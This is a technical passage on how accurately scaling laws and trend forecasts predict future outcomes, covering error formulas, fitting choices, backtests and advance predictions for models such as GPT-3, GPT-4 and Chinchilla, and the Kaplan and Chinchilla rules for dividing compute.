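Suppose a forecaster has m past yearly changes in log cost and wants to forecast τ years ahead. The natural estimate of the drift is the average of the m changes, written μ̂. The forecast starts from the latest observation and adds μ̂ for each year, which gives y(t) + μ̂τ. Subtracting this from the actual outcome leaves

error = τ(μ − μ̂) + n(t+1) + … + n(t+τ)

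Let K be the yearly volatility, meaning the standard deviation of one year's shock. If the shocks are independent, their variances add, so the τ future shocks contribute a variance of τK². The average of m past changes has a variance of K²/m. The forecaster repeats the mistake in the drift every year for τ years, which multiplies the error by τ and its variance by τ². The past shocks that distorted the drift are independent of the future ones, so the two variances add up to

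K²(τ + τ²/m)

In practice the forecaster must estimate K from the same m changes. Farmer and Lafond therefore express the error in units of the estimated volatility. The expected squared error is then

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The fraction at the front accounts for the possibility that the estimate of K happens to be too small, which makes the eventual error look large by comparison. It equals 2 when m is 5 and about 1.06 when m is 37. The formula works only when m is greater than 3.

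The term τ comes from future shocks, which nobody can know in advance, so it would remain even with unlimited past data. The term τ²/m comes from error in the estimated drift, and a longer history reduces it. The two terms are equal when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data go back. Beyond that point, the drift error contributes more than the future shocks, and the typical forecast error grows almost in proportion to the horizon rather than to its square root.

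### Transistor costs ten years ahead

Farmer and Lafond's data include 38 yearly observations of the cost of a transistor, which give 37 changes. The drift in log cost is −0.50 a year, so the cost falls about 39% annually, and the volatility is 0.24. Over ten years the drift adds up to −5, so the central forecast is a fall in cost by a factor of e⁵, or about 148.

With 37 past changes, the expected squared error is 36/34 × (10 + 100/37), or about 13.5. Its square root is 3.67. Multiplying that by the volatility of 0.24 gives 0.88, so the typical error is a factor of e^0.88, or about 2.4. With only five past changes and the same estimates of drift and volatility, the expected squared error is 60 and the typical error is a factor of about 6.4.

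| Past changes | Squared error, in volatility units | Typical error | 95% range for the fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 13.5 | factor of 2.4 | 26-fold to 840-fold |
| 5 | 60 | factor of 6.4 | 4-fold to 5,700-fold |

The 95% ranges come from the Student t distribution, which allows for more extreme errors when the history is short. Farmer and Lafond show that it is the right distribution when the volatility is an estimate. Even the forecaster with five past changes could be confident that transistors would get cheaper, because the drift is twice the volatility. The direction is harder to predict for aluminium, which has a drift of about −0.02 and a volatility of 0.08. With 39 past changes, the central forecast is an 18% fall over ten years, but the typical error is 34%, so four decades of data would not settle whether the price would fall at all.

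These figures leave out autocorrelation, the tendency of one year's shock to carry over into the next. When bad years tend to follow bad years, the shocks cancel each other less and the forecast error grows faster. Part of the carry-over may be an artefact of the data, because averaging a cost over each year creates autocorrelation even when the shocks themselves are independent. When Farmer and Lafond ignored autocorrelation, their formula predicted squared errors about half as large as those they observed. In their extended model, a fraction θ of each shock carries over to the next year, and setting θ to 0.63 for all technologies matched the observed errors. That value would raise the typical transistor error from a factor of 2.4 to about 3.3, while the value estimated from the transistor data alone, 0.19, would raise it to about 2.8.

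Both versions of the formula also assume that the drift stays the same. A structural break, which is a lasting change in the slope or level of the trend, violates that assumption. This is one reason some forecasters damp a trend by shrinking its slope each year.

### Small errors in an exponent

A scaling law behaves more like the fixed line than the random walk, with the logarithm of compute in place of the year. Each training run starts afresh, so an unlucky run at one model size does not shift the loss at the next. The main risk is therefore a wrong slope. Zhao and Ren note that the effect of a slope error grows with the logarithmic distance from the data.

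Kaplan's compute law has an exponent of 0.05, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 11%, and four such increases cut it by 37%. If the true exponent is 0.045, the loss after four increases will be 10^(0.005 × 4), or 1.047, times the forecast.

Loss responds so weakly to compute that, on the predicted curve, a 5% difference in loss corresponds to a factor of 10^(0.02/0.05), or about 2.5, in compute. With a 5% error, a laboratory that planned its budget to reach a particular loss would need roughly two and a half times as much hardware as it expected.

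An exponent can easily be off by 0.005. If ten runs are spread evenly over three orders of magnitude of compute, and each has a random error of 3.5% in its loss, the textbook formula for a fitted slope gives a standard error of almost exactly 0.005. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2024) reports 3.5% as the largest variation found in earlier work between random restarts of the same model, so most experiments should have smaller errors.

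Choshen and colleagues fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to published models and concluded that the best error one can typically expect is about 4%. This error in loss is large relative to the small changes being forecast, at about a third of the gain from a tenfold increase in compute. A fairer standard is a forecast that the large model will do no better than the best small one, which was wrong by 18% on average. The fitted laws were therefore informative about the larger models, but much less so than the 4% figure alone suggests.

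Their results also show directly, if roughly, how error grows with distance. For OPT, a family of language models from Meta, they took the constants describing the effect of model size from another family and estimated the rest from a single OPT model. Predictions for the 175-billion-parameter version were off by 15% when that single model had 30 billion parameters, 25% when it had 13 billion and 37% when it had 8.7 billion. OPT was the worst case. In the Pythia family, predictions for a model 34 times larger were still reliable when the fit used enough runs, and across all the families, starting closer to the target did not help strongly or consistently. Including one anomalous model in the fit could increase the error more than extrapolating further.

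### The unknown floor

The calculation above used a formula without a floor. Most recent formulas include one, which the forecaster has to estimate from models that may be far above it.

The floor and the exponent can compensate for each other. A higher floor leaves less loss to remove, so the fitted exponent must be larger for the curve to pass through the same points. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), which compares training methods, the exponent fitted to the same data ranged from 0.048 to 0.074, depending on the limit placed on the floor. Ten times the compute removes about 10% of the loss above the floor at the lower exponent and about 16% at the higher one. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns about the same distortion and advises checking whether the errors of a fit show a pattern, as well as looking at the exponent.

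Lourie and colleagues fitted curves to independent samples of 128 small runs each, with models of 4 million to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed well near the data, but their estimated floors varied widely. At a large enough scale, the power-law part of the formula nearly vanishes and the forecast is little more than the estimated floor. A researcher who compares two model designs by extrapolating their curves that far is therefore comparing two noisy estimates of the floor. Lourie and colleagues extrapolated successfully across one order of magnitude, but they consider estimates of the floor unreliable until the loss has started to level off.

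Forecasters seldom report this kind of uncertainty, so it is easy to miss. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) notes that most methods for fitting scaling laws produce a single best estimate with no range around it. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) searched for all the sets of constants that fit about as well as the best one, and found many whose predictions diverged substantially.

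### How much the fitting choices matter

A forecaster makes many decisions when fitting a scaling curve, including how to tune the models, which runs to keep, how to count parameters and how to search for the best constants. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found that only 28 described their curve-fitting method and only 19 supplied their analysis code. Most of the papers that stated the number of data points behind each law used fewer than 50, and the smallest number was four.

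Li and colleagues tested how much such decisions matter by varying them one at a time on three collections of training runs, including their own models of 12 million to 1 billion parameters. They mainly compared the best model size that each fitted law predicted for a given compute budget.

Using one learning rate for all model sizes, instead of tuning it for each, substantially changed the resulting scaling law. The learning rate sets how far each training step changes the model, and the best value differs between small and large models. A rate that suits the largest models makes the smallest perform worse, and vice versa, so using a single rate changes the slope of the curve as well as adding scatter.

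The optimal ratio of tokens to parameters also depended on the range of the data. When Li and colleagues kept only runs with at most 18 tokens of text per parameter, the law gave an optimum below 18 for budgets above 10²² operations, and when they kept only runs with at least 22, it gave one above 22. Someone who had seen only half the runs could mistake either result for a real finding. Leaving out the largest models also shifted the optimum substantially.

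Even the search for the best constants can go wrong. The software starts from a guess and improves it step by step, so it may stop at a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall. On data from DeepMind's Chinchilla models, whose original fit is disputed, starting from the published constants led back to nearly the published law, but a search from 4,500 starting points found constants that fitted better. The procedure consistently gave a single data point as the best amount of training data when it used Kaplan and colleagues' formula for model size and data together. Li and colleagues suspect that this is partly because Kaplan's 2020 paper describes its methods only sparsely.

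These refits probably overstate the problem for someone who only wants to predict the loss. Near the best division of a budget, making the model somewhat larger or smaller hardly changes the loss, so the recommended size can change a lot without much effect on the predicted loss. But loss predictions also depend on fitting choices, such as which measurements to include. For some model families, Choshen and colleagues had errors above 15% when they used all the measurements taken during training, and 4% to 10% when they dropped those from the first 10 billion tokens.

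### Why a good fit is weak evidence

The curve that passes closest to the data, which is the one usually chosen, does not always give the best forecast. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai, 2022) fitted a power law with a floor to the error rate of an image-recognition model trained on up to 500 million images. Exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 fitted almost equally well, and 0.24 fitted best. But 0.40 best predicted the error rate after one to two billion images, only two to four times beyond the fitted data. Ten times the data would remove 42% of the error above the floor at an exponent of 0.24 and 60% at 0.40.

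One cause of such failures is that learning curves often have an early stretch that is not a power law. A model trained on very little data does no better than guessing. With more data it improves quickly, and only later settles into a steady slope. When a simple formula is fitted to the whole curve, the early points shift its exponent. Choosing a formula by how closely it fits also favors formulas with more adjustable constants, because an extra constant can never make the best fit worse, even if it only fits noise.

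A better test is to hide the largest runs, fit the curve to the smaller ones, and measure how well it predicts the hidden results. This matches how scaling laws are used, and it gives no automatic advantage to curves with extra constants. But Li and colleagues report that most of the papers they surveyed did not validate their laws in any meaningful way. They also found no agreement on how many orders of magnitude a law can safely be extrapolated.

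Held-out tests have not produced an agreed winner among the curves either. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues proposed a formula that levels off near the rate of random guessing, and it extrapolated better than three older ones across their tasks. A few weeks later, a more flexible curve beat it on the same benchmark. In 2026, Bryant and Liu's *Practical Scaling Laws* introduced a formula with a separate term for overfitting, which happens when a model memorizes a small dataset. On the Chinchilla data, with roughly the tenth of runs that used the most compute hidden, its typical error was about 0.8%, against 2.3% for the standard formula and 6.7% for the flexible curve. The flexible curve was at a disadvantage because it was limited to a single measure of scale, while the other two had separate terms for model size and data. In all three comparisons, the winning curve was designed by the people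 running the test. This can happen without cheating, because inventors know their own formula best, and someone who tries enough curves on the same hidden runs will eventually find one that fits them by chance.

### Breaks beyond the data

The flexible curve came from Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*. Their idea was to join several power laws smoothly, so that the slope can change at one or more points. With a single break, the formula is

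y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

where x is the scale, such as compute or the amount of data, and y is the loss or error. The constant a is the floor, b sets the height of the curve and c₀ is its initial slope. The break occurs around x = d. When x is much smaller than d, the last bracket is close to 1 and has no effect. When x is much larger, the bracket behaves like (x/d)^(−c₁), so the slope becomes c₀ + c₁. The constant f controls how sharp the change is, and a small f gives a sudden bend. Each further break adds three more constants.

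With enough breaks, this formula can fit any smooth curve, so a close fit doesn't show that it forecasts well. Caballero and colleagues therefore tested it on data points left out of the fitting. It gave the best extrapolation on 69% of the image tasks and 75% of the language tasks in the benchmark, compared with 14% and 10% for the next best formula. It can also describe cases that a simple power law cannot, such as performance that temporarily worsens as a model grows.

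In nearly all of these tests, however, the fit already included points around a break. Caballero and colleagues tested what happens without those points, using a small model that learns to add four-digit numbers. Its error falls slowly until the training set reaches about 415 examples, then drops steeply. Their formula predicted the rest of the curve only when the fit included training sets of at least 720 examples. To check whether noise was the obstacle, they generated noise-free data from the fitted formula itself, as if they had averaged over infinitely many runs. The fit still had to include training sets of at least 415 examples, the size at which the break occurs.

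Before a sharp break, the constants d, f and c₁ have almost no effect on the curve, so data from smaller scales contain almost no information about them. More careful measurement at those scales therefore cannot reveal the break. Caballero and colleagues say they know of no way to extrapolate past a sharp break that lies far enough beyond the data.

A held-out test has the same limit. It can reveal a break between the smaller runs and the held-out ones, but not a break beyond the largest completed run. The error formulas don't cover this risk either, since they hold only if the fitted line or drift continues. A warning would have to come from other evidence, such as the change that Cagnetta and colleagues measured in how quickly correlations fade with distance in Wikipedia text, or how often similar trends have broken in the past.

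## Experiments that predicted the loss of larger models

The most direct test of a scaling law is to train a model larger than any used to fit the law and compare its loss with the forecast. An advance prediction is stronger evidence than a backtest, provided that the forecasters would also have published a failed prediction. Of the four main studies from 2017 to 2020, only one included a test of its formula on larger runs, and that test was a backtest.

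### Learning curves in four domains

Hestness and colleagues measured learning curves by training leading models in each domain on random subsets of the training data. Each subset was about twice as large as the one before, and the sizes spanned two to three orders of magnitude. For each subset, they searched for the model size and settings that gave the lowest error on separate data, then fitted a power law to these lowest errors. The experiments took about 50 years of GPU time.

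| Task | Exponent | Error removed by ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | −0.066 | 14% |
| Predicting the next character | −0.094 | 19% |
| Translation | −0.128 | 26% |
| Speech recognition | −0.299 | 50% |
| Images, first guess only | −0.309 | 51% |
| Images, any of five guesses | −0.488 | 67% |
| Earlier theories | −0.5 or −1 | 68% or 90% |

The gap between measurement and theory was widest for language. One possible reason is that the theories describe a model of fixed size, while the measured curves use a bigger model for each bigger dataset. When Hestness and colleagues kept the size of two translation models fixed, the exponents became −0.36 and −0.30. Part of that change probably came from including a floor in the new fits, which makes a fitted exponent steeper. The exponent also depends on the metric as well as the task. The same image classifiers had an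 exponent of −0.309 when only the first guess counted and −0.488, almost the theoretical value, when any of five guesses could be right.

All of these were fits to finished runs. Hestness and colleagues projected the curves forward but did not hold back a larger run to check them. At the largest dataset sizes, errors tended to drift above the line. For language models, they took this as a sign of poor settings and searched for better ones, and the retuned word models ended up on the line or just above it. Retuning was sensible, and it could not have brought a model down to an error it was incapable of reaching. But retuning only the runs that miss makes the line look more accurate than it was.

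### The first backtest

Rosenfeld and colleagues did hold back larger runs. They trained image classifiers and language models at up to eight sizes, each a quarter of the next, on up to seven amounts of data, each half of the next. To cover models too small to learn anything, they put their sum of two power laws and a floor, here written e, inside a second formula:

error = ε₀ × e / √(e² + η²)

Here ε₀ is the error of random guessing and η is a fitted constant. When e is much larger than η, the error stays near ε₀. When e is much smaller than η, the error is proportional to e and follows the power laws.

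On ImageNet, they fitted this formula to the 20 combinations with at most a sixteenth of the full model's 25.5 million parameters and at most an eighth of the 1.2 million images. They then predicted the results for the combinations that were larger in both respects, the biggest of which needed 128 times as much compute as the largest run in the fit. The average error was 4.5%. In a similar test on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, it was 0.5%. Overestimates cancel underestimates in these averages. The typical error, allowing for the spread that Rosenfeld and colleagues also report, was about 6.5% on ImageNet and 1.8% on WikiText-103.

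As in any backtest, the researchers already knew the answers, which could have influenced their choice of formula. But they also published results for many other ways of splitting the runs, and reported that the method fails if the small models do little better than guessing or if there are fewer runs than constants to fit.

### Three power laws for language

Kaplan and colleagues covered a far wider range than either of these studies. Their models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, and their datasets between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They reported a separate law for each resource, which holds when the other resources are plentiful:

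L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 for N parameters

L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 for D tokens of text

L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 for C petaflop/s-days of compute

Ten times the text removes 20% of the loss, compared with 16% for parameters and 11% for compute.

The straight lines depended on some decisions about what to count. Kaplan and colleagues left out the parameters that turn tokens into numbers and back, because including them made the trend less clear. They dropped networks with a single layer from the compute fit. Their fixed batch size (the amount of text a model processes between updates) had wasted some compute, so they also adjusted the compute of each run to what it would have been with smaller batches. Before this adjustment, the compute exponent was 0.057. They said forecasters should use the adjusted law.

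"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (Kaplan et al., 2020) includes one check that resembles a prediction. Kaplan et al. used a formula fitted to the course of individual training runs to derive the exponent relating loss to compute. They got 0.054, close to the 0.050 they had measured directly. The fits agree with each other, but both came from overlapping sets of runs, and the paper contains no test on a larger model.

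### Where two of the laws collide

Kaplan and colleagues expected their own scaling laws to fail because two of them contradict each other at large enough amounts of compute. Their formula for efficient training uses roughly 2 × 10¹⁰ × C^0.27 tokens, where C is compute in petaflop/s-days. At a thousand petaflop/s-days, that is about 130 billion tokens. The data law gives 1.77 as the lowest possible loss with that much text, and the compute law predicts 1.88, so the two are consistent. At a million petaflop/s-days, the formula gives about 830 billion tokens, and the lowest possible loss under the data law is 1.49. The compute law predicts 1.33, which is impossible if the data law is right.

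With these numbers, the two curves cross at about 11,000 petaflop/s-days, close to Kaplan's estimate. The paper's second version of the recipe, for training with larger batches, uses 4 × 10¹⁰ × C^0.26 tokens. With that version, the curves cross at roughly 100,000 petaflop/s-days.

Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that the crossing marked the point, at a loss of about 1.7, where a model would have extracted all the reliable information in text. This does not follow from the contradiction, which shows that the two laws and the recipe cannot all hold at that scale, but not which of them will fail. Developers later changed the recipe and added text much faster, because the 2020 advice on model size turned out to be wrong.

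### Images, video and mathematics

Henighan and colleagues obtained their curves for other kinds of data with the same type of network, apart from small changes such as its ratio of width to depth. Only language did without a floor. For images of 32 by 32 pixels, for example, they obtained

L = 2.21 + (3.6 × 10⁻⁹ / C)^0.10

so ten times the compute removes about 21% of the loss above the floor. The exponent was 0.19 for images of 8 by 8 pixels, 0.14 for video and 0.17 for mathematics problems. Some of the smallest image and video models, with around 10,000 parameters, did worse than the curves implied.

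On the tiny 8-by-8 images, the loss came unusually close to its floor. The floor was about 602, summed over a whole image, and models with around a billion parameters came within a few units of it. Even this close to the floor, the loss above it still followed a straight line. This supports the formula more strongly than a fit far from the floor would, although the floor was itself a fitted constant.

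Like Kaplan's paper, this one reports fits but no held-out runs. It does forecast that predicting the last frame of a 16-frame video almost perfectly would take about 10¹³ parameters and 10⁴ petaflop/s-days. That is more than 50 times as many parameters as GPT-3 has, so few organisations could have afforded to test the forecast.

### GPT-3 and Gopher

OpenAI itself ran the first large test of the language curve. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models of 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The largest, GPT-3, used about 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute. Brown and colleagues found that the power law continued for two more orders of magnitude of compute with "only a slight (if any) departure". Henighan and colleagues give the compute law for these models as (3.47 × 10⁸ / C)^0.048. An exponent of 0.048 instead of 0.050 changes the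 loss by less than 1% over two orders of magnitude of compute.

The predicted level of the loss can be checked as well as the slope. At GPT-3's compute, Kaplan's adjusted law gives a loss of 1.76, the unadjusted one gives 1.61, and the curve fitted to the GPT-3 models gives 1.73. The comparison is rough because the two projects used different text, but the adjusted law was clearly the better predictor. Kaplan and colleagues had already recommended using it, so OpenAI did not choose it after seeing the results.

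Kaplan and colleagues published their formula four months before the GPT-3 paper, but they gave no expected loss for a model of GPT-3's size. Outsiders also could not see what OpenAI's researchers expected when they started training. Kaplan and his nine co-authors also co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, so they were judging their own forecast. Because the formula was public, they would have found it hard to hide a large miss if they published the model's loss. But they could have abandoned a disappointing run and published nothing.

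At least one developer reported that a large model departed from the trend of smaller ones. An appendix to *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's paper on the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher, compares loss with model size. The losses of the smaller models, from 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters, lay close to a power law, but Gopher "noticeably deviates" from it. The power law was accurate for a collection of old books but far off for many other kinds of text, especially summaries. The paper suggests that either Gopher had too little training or the power law bends at this scale.

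Kaplan's results favour the first explanation. Kaplan and colleagues had estimated that a model with N parameters needs at least 5,000 × N^0.74 tokens to avoid a noticeable penalty from limited data, or about 100 billion tokens for 7.1 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion for Gopher. DeepMind trained all these models on 300 billion tokens. That was enough for a law based on model size alone to hold for the smaller models, but too little for Gopher. The rule extrapolates from models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, but a forecaster who had applied it would have expected some error in the prediction for Gopher.

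### GPT-4's final loss

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a much longer extrapolation. The company fitted a power law plus a constant to the losses of models trained by the same methods as GPT-4 with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. It used the curve to predict GPT-4's final loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. According to the report, OpenAI made this prediction shortly after the run started, without using any partial results, and the prediction was highly accurate. A graph shows GPT-4 almost exactly on the fitted line.

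This is a genuine advance prediction, and a 10,000-fold increase in compute is large enough to reveal a wrong slope. With Kaplan's exponent, that increase would cut the loss by 37%, so a forecaster who assumed little change would not have done well.

OpenAI did not disclose enough for anyone else to check the result. The report omits GPT-4's size, training data and total compute, and the graph shows compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. It also omits the constants of the fit and the percentage error. OpenAI published the forecast and the outcome together, along with a predicted coding score, in a report on a successful product, and it would have had little reason to publicize a failure. OpenAI has continued to measure loss on its own code, and in November 2026 it published a series for 2022 to 2026.

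The secrecy matters less than it would for an isolated result. The published GPT-3 results had already extended the curve, and other groups can run the same kind of test on smaller models, as several did in 2026.

### Particle collisions

Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026), in *Predict before you train*, tested a scaling law on data from particle physics. They used a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to classify jets into 210 categories. A jet is a narrow spray of particles from a collision, and the network reads it as a list of those particles. The training set contained about a billion jets.

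They fitted the now-standard formula, Rosenfeld's sum of two power laws and a floor, to 136 small runs, each using at most 3 × 10¹⁸ operations. They then trained five larger models with up to 113 times that compute. The forecast loss for the smallest of the five was 0.66% too low. The other four forecasts were within 0.34%, and the mean error was 0.26%.

The measured losses of the five models ranged only from 0.786 down to 0.758, so any reasonable guess near those values would have had a small percentage error. But the fitted formula implies that the best small run had a loss of about 0.84. A forecast of no further improvement would therefore have been wrong by 6% to 10%, which is on average more than 20 times the error of the actual predictions.

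The forecast succeeded even though the fit barely constrained some of its constants. The exponent for model size could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.29, and the floor on the loss anywhere from zero to about 0.2. The forecast still worked because the term for data accounts for more than 90% of the predicted loss for these five models, and the small runs determined that term well over the relevant range. The same fit cannot usefully estimate how low the loss could ever go.

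The large runs also used batches 32 times larger than the small runs did, and went through the data about 2.8 times, while no small run completed a single pass. The forecast held despite these differences, which counts in its favour. But Uslu and colleagues measured loss on the training data, and by the end the large models had seen those jets before, which may have lowered their loss a little. They trained the large models after making the fit, but published the forecast and the results together in August 2026. Their code and trained models are public, so other physicists can repeat the test.

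### Rival formulas on the same runs

The standard formula assumes that model size and data act separately. Ten times the data takes the same amount off the loss whether the model is large or small. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, checked this against Farseer, a public set of 404 training runs for language models of 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters. They found that larger models gain more from extra data. To allow for this, they raised the two power-law terms to a common power k:

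L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and E is the floor. When k is 1, this is the standard formula. They tested both formulas, and a more complicated one from the Farseer researchers, on runs left out of the fit. The table gives the average error.

| Formula | Larger models | More data | Far beyond the fit in both | Far beyond the fit in both, Meta's own runs |
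|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 5.2% |
| Farseer | 2.4% | 4.1% | 2.4% | 4.0% |
| Skaling | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2.3% | 0.7% |

The new formula does better than the standard one in every column, but by varying amounts. In the hardest test on the Farseer data, with models of up to 25 billion parameters, all three formulas had nearly the same error. The large gain in the last column was measured on only three runs, which Videau and colleagues trained themselves at Meta. The Farseer formula is also newer than the standard one, but it did worse when only the models or only the datasets were larger.

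The choice of formula mattered more when there were fewer data to fit. Videau and colleagues also fitted each formula to only small models with varying amounts of data and models of varying size with little data. On the Farseer runs, this took about a tenth of the compute. The standard formula's error in the hardest test rose to 9.8%, while the new formula's fell slightly, to 1.5%. A better formula is therefore most useful to a laboratory that can do only small runs.

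Bryant and Liu reached a similar conclusion with a formula that has a separate term for overfitting. When they held out roughly the tenth of the Farseer runs that used the most compute, the standard formula had a typical error of 2.2%, and a version that discounts repeated data had 1.7%. Their own formula did better than both, and it came first in 16 of their 18 tests across nine datasets. These are backtests, because the Farseer runs were public before either group designed its formula, and both groups were again testing their own formulas. Even so, several formulas had errors of 1% to 3%.

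### Very small models

Many researchers had concluded that scaling laws are unreliable for models below about 100 million parameters. Lourie and colleagues traced the problem to tuning. They fitted a law to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters, used models of 67 million and 134 million to check their methods, and kept 268 million for the final test. Because they increased the data along with the model, going from 34 million to 268 million parameters took about 60 times as much compute.

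They varied how many combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, they tried at each size. When they kept the best of 4 combinations, they saw no law, and with 16 the results were still too noisy to fit. With 64 the law appeared but extrapolated poorly. With 256 it accurately predicted the loss of the larger models. Among other improvements, lowering the learning rate towards the end of training cut the squared error of the test predictions by 98%. How they counted parameters, which earlier researchers had argued over, made little difference.

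Small models need this much searching because fewer settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations of settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher who tries only a few combinations will therefore tend to underestimate small models more than large ones, which makes the fitted line too steep and the forecast too optimistic.

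A thorough search is practical at this scale because one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million. The result also helps explain why earlier attempts to reproduce scaling laws disagreed, although it does not show that tuning caused every disagreement.

Rosenfeld and colleagues, by contrast, kept most settings the same at every size and still extrapolated well from small models. The two results are compatible if each law applies only to models trained by the procedure used to fit it. A law fitted to untuned models can predict how an untuned larger model will do, but not how well a carefully tuned one could do.

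### When the recipe changes

In nearly all these tests, the large model had the same kind of network, the same source of data and much the same training method as the small ones. The tests are good evidence that, under those conditions, researchers can predict the loss of models that need about a hundred times the compute of those used in the fit, often to within 1% or 2%. The GPT-4 prediction suggests that a well-equipped laboratory can extrapolate much further.

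In the simplest case, a change to the training recipe moves the whole loss curve up or down without changing its slope. Hestness and colleagues reported this pattern. The exponents for two quite different word-model designs agreed to within about 1%, and changing the training method lowered the loss of their character models by about 5% with hardly any effect on the slope. If every change behaved like this, a few small runs with the new recipe would be enough to correct a forecast.

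But some changes have effects that depend on scale or context. Kaplan and colleagues found that transformers and LSTMs, an older design, predicted words near the start of a passage equally well, but the LSTMs fell behind on later words, where there was more earlier text to use. A forecaster who had tested both designs only on short passages would have missed the transformers' advantage.

Small experiments may not even show which of two recipes will be better at scale. Lourie and colleagues compared two placements of the normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside a network in a manageable range. When they let each design have its own floor, the loss it approaches with scale, the extrapolated curves eventually put the older placement ahead, but the newer one stayed ahead when they assumed a common floor. Both versions predicted the loss of the held-out models about equally well, so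 this test didn't show which assumption about the floor was right.

Changing the data causes similar problems. Kaplan and colleagues trained models on web pages and tested them on books and Wikipedia. The loss was higher than on web pages by a roughly constant amount, and it kept falling as the models grew. This is reassuring about new test data but provides little evidence about new training data. Henighan and colleagues tested their mathematics models on problems harder than any in training. Larger models did better on these only to the extent that they also did better on problems of ordinary difficulty, so size brought no additional ability to generalize.

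A fixed-recipe forecast of the loss can therefore be too high or too low. Developers usually adopt a new method because it lowers the loss, and the next large model then does better than the old curve predicts. If they run short of good new text and have to repeat or replace what they used before, the model may do worse than predicted.

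## Why the 2020 advice on model size was wrong

Kaplan and colleagues published loss curves and a rule for dividing a compute budget between a larger model and more text. The curves predicted the loss of larger models fairly well, but the rule was badly wrong. For about two years, developers trained oversized models on too little text.

### Two rules for the same budget

With a fixed compute budget C, a larger model has to train on proportionally less text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of text as C^0.27. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), put both exponents at about 0.50. People usually call this the Chinchilla rule, after the model the team trained to test it.

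The table shows how a hundredfold increase in compute would change model size and training data under each rule, starting from a model with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens of text.

| | Kaplan | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in model size | 29 times | 10 times |
| Growth in text | 3.5 times | 10 times |
| New model size | 29 billion parameters | 10 billion parameters |
| New amount of text | 69 billion tokens | 200 billion tokens |
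| Tokens per parameter | 2.4 | 20 |

Developers at the time hardly increased the amount of training text as their models grew. GPT-3, Jurassic-1 and Gopher had between 175 and 280 billion parameters, and all three were trained on about 300 billion tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters but was trained on only 270 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model of about that size should have been trained on 11 trillion.

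They based their rule on more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the exponents in three ways. They trained each of a range of model sizes for four different lengths of time, and recorded which run had the lowest loss at each amount of compute. They also fixed nine compute budgets, varied the model size within each, and used a parabola to find the size with the lowest loss. Finally, they fitted Rosenfeld's sum of two power laws and a floor, with N for parameters and D for tokens,

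L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

to all the final losses. The exponents for model size were 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46.

Under the formula, a compute budget is best divided when making the model 1% larger would lower the loss by as much as the matching 1% cut in text would raise it. This happens when αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, so the best model size N grows as C^(β/(α+β)). The rule for dividing compute therefore depends on the ratio of two fitted exponents, and a modest error in either one changes it.

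### Chinchilla and Gopher

The new estimates put the best model size for the compute DeepMind had used on Gopher at 40 to 70 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It had a quarter as many parameters as Gopher and was trained on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla answered 67.6% of questions correctly on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. On BIG-bench, a collection of varied tasks, Chinchilla scored 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%. Chinchilla also had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of a large text collection, although its larger training set may have included some of the test text.

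The comparison was not perfectly controlled. Chinchilla used a better optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training), a slightly different mix of text and a slightly different way of splitting it into tokens. Gopher also did not follow Kaplan's rule exactly. For the amount of computation used to train Gopher, and with the batch size that Kaplan and colleagues recommended, their formula gives about 480 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, which is even further from Chinchilla than Gopher was.

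A smaller experiment tested the two rules directly. For a training budget of 10²¹ operations, Kaplan's rule gives 4.68 billion parameters and the Chinchilla rule gives 2.86 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues trained one model close to each size, with the same batch size, learning rate and proportions. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

### What tilted the line

To estimate an allocation exponent, researchers find the best model size at several small budgets and fit a straight line to the results on logarithmic axes. The slope of the line is the exponent. A mistake that halves the apparent best size at every budget lowers the line without changing its slope, but one that lowers the apparent best size mainly at the smallest budgets makes the line too steep. The error then grows as researchers extend the line to larger budgets.

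Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule. After a short warm-up, the learning rate usually falls gradually, which lowers the final loss. Kaplan's runs all used a schedule that reduced the rate to zero over about 130 billion tokens. Most of the measurements at small budgets came from early in such a run, while the rate was still high, so the loss was higher than it would have been in a run planned to end there. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that these measurements understated how well models do with little text and contributed to the wrong exponent.

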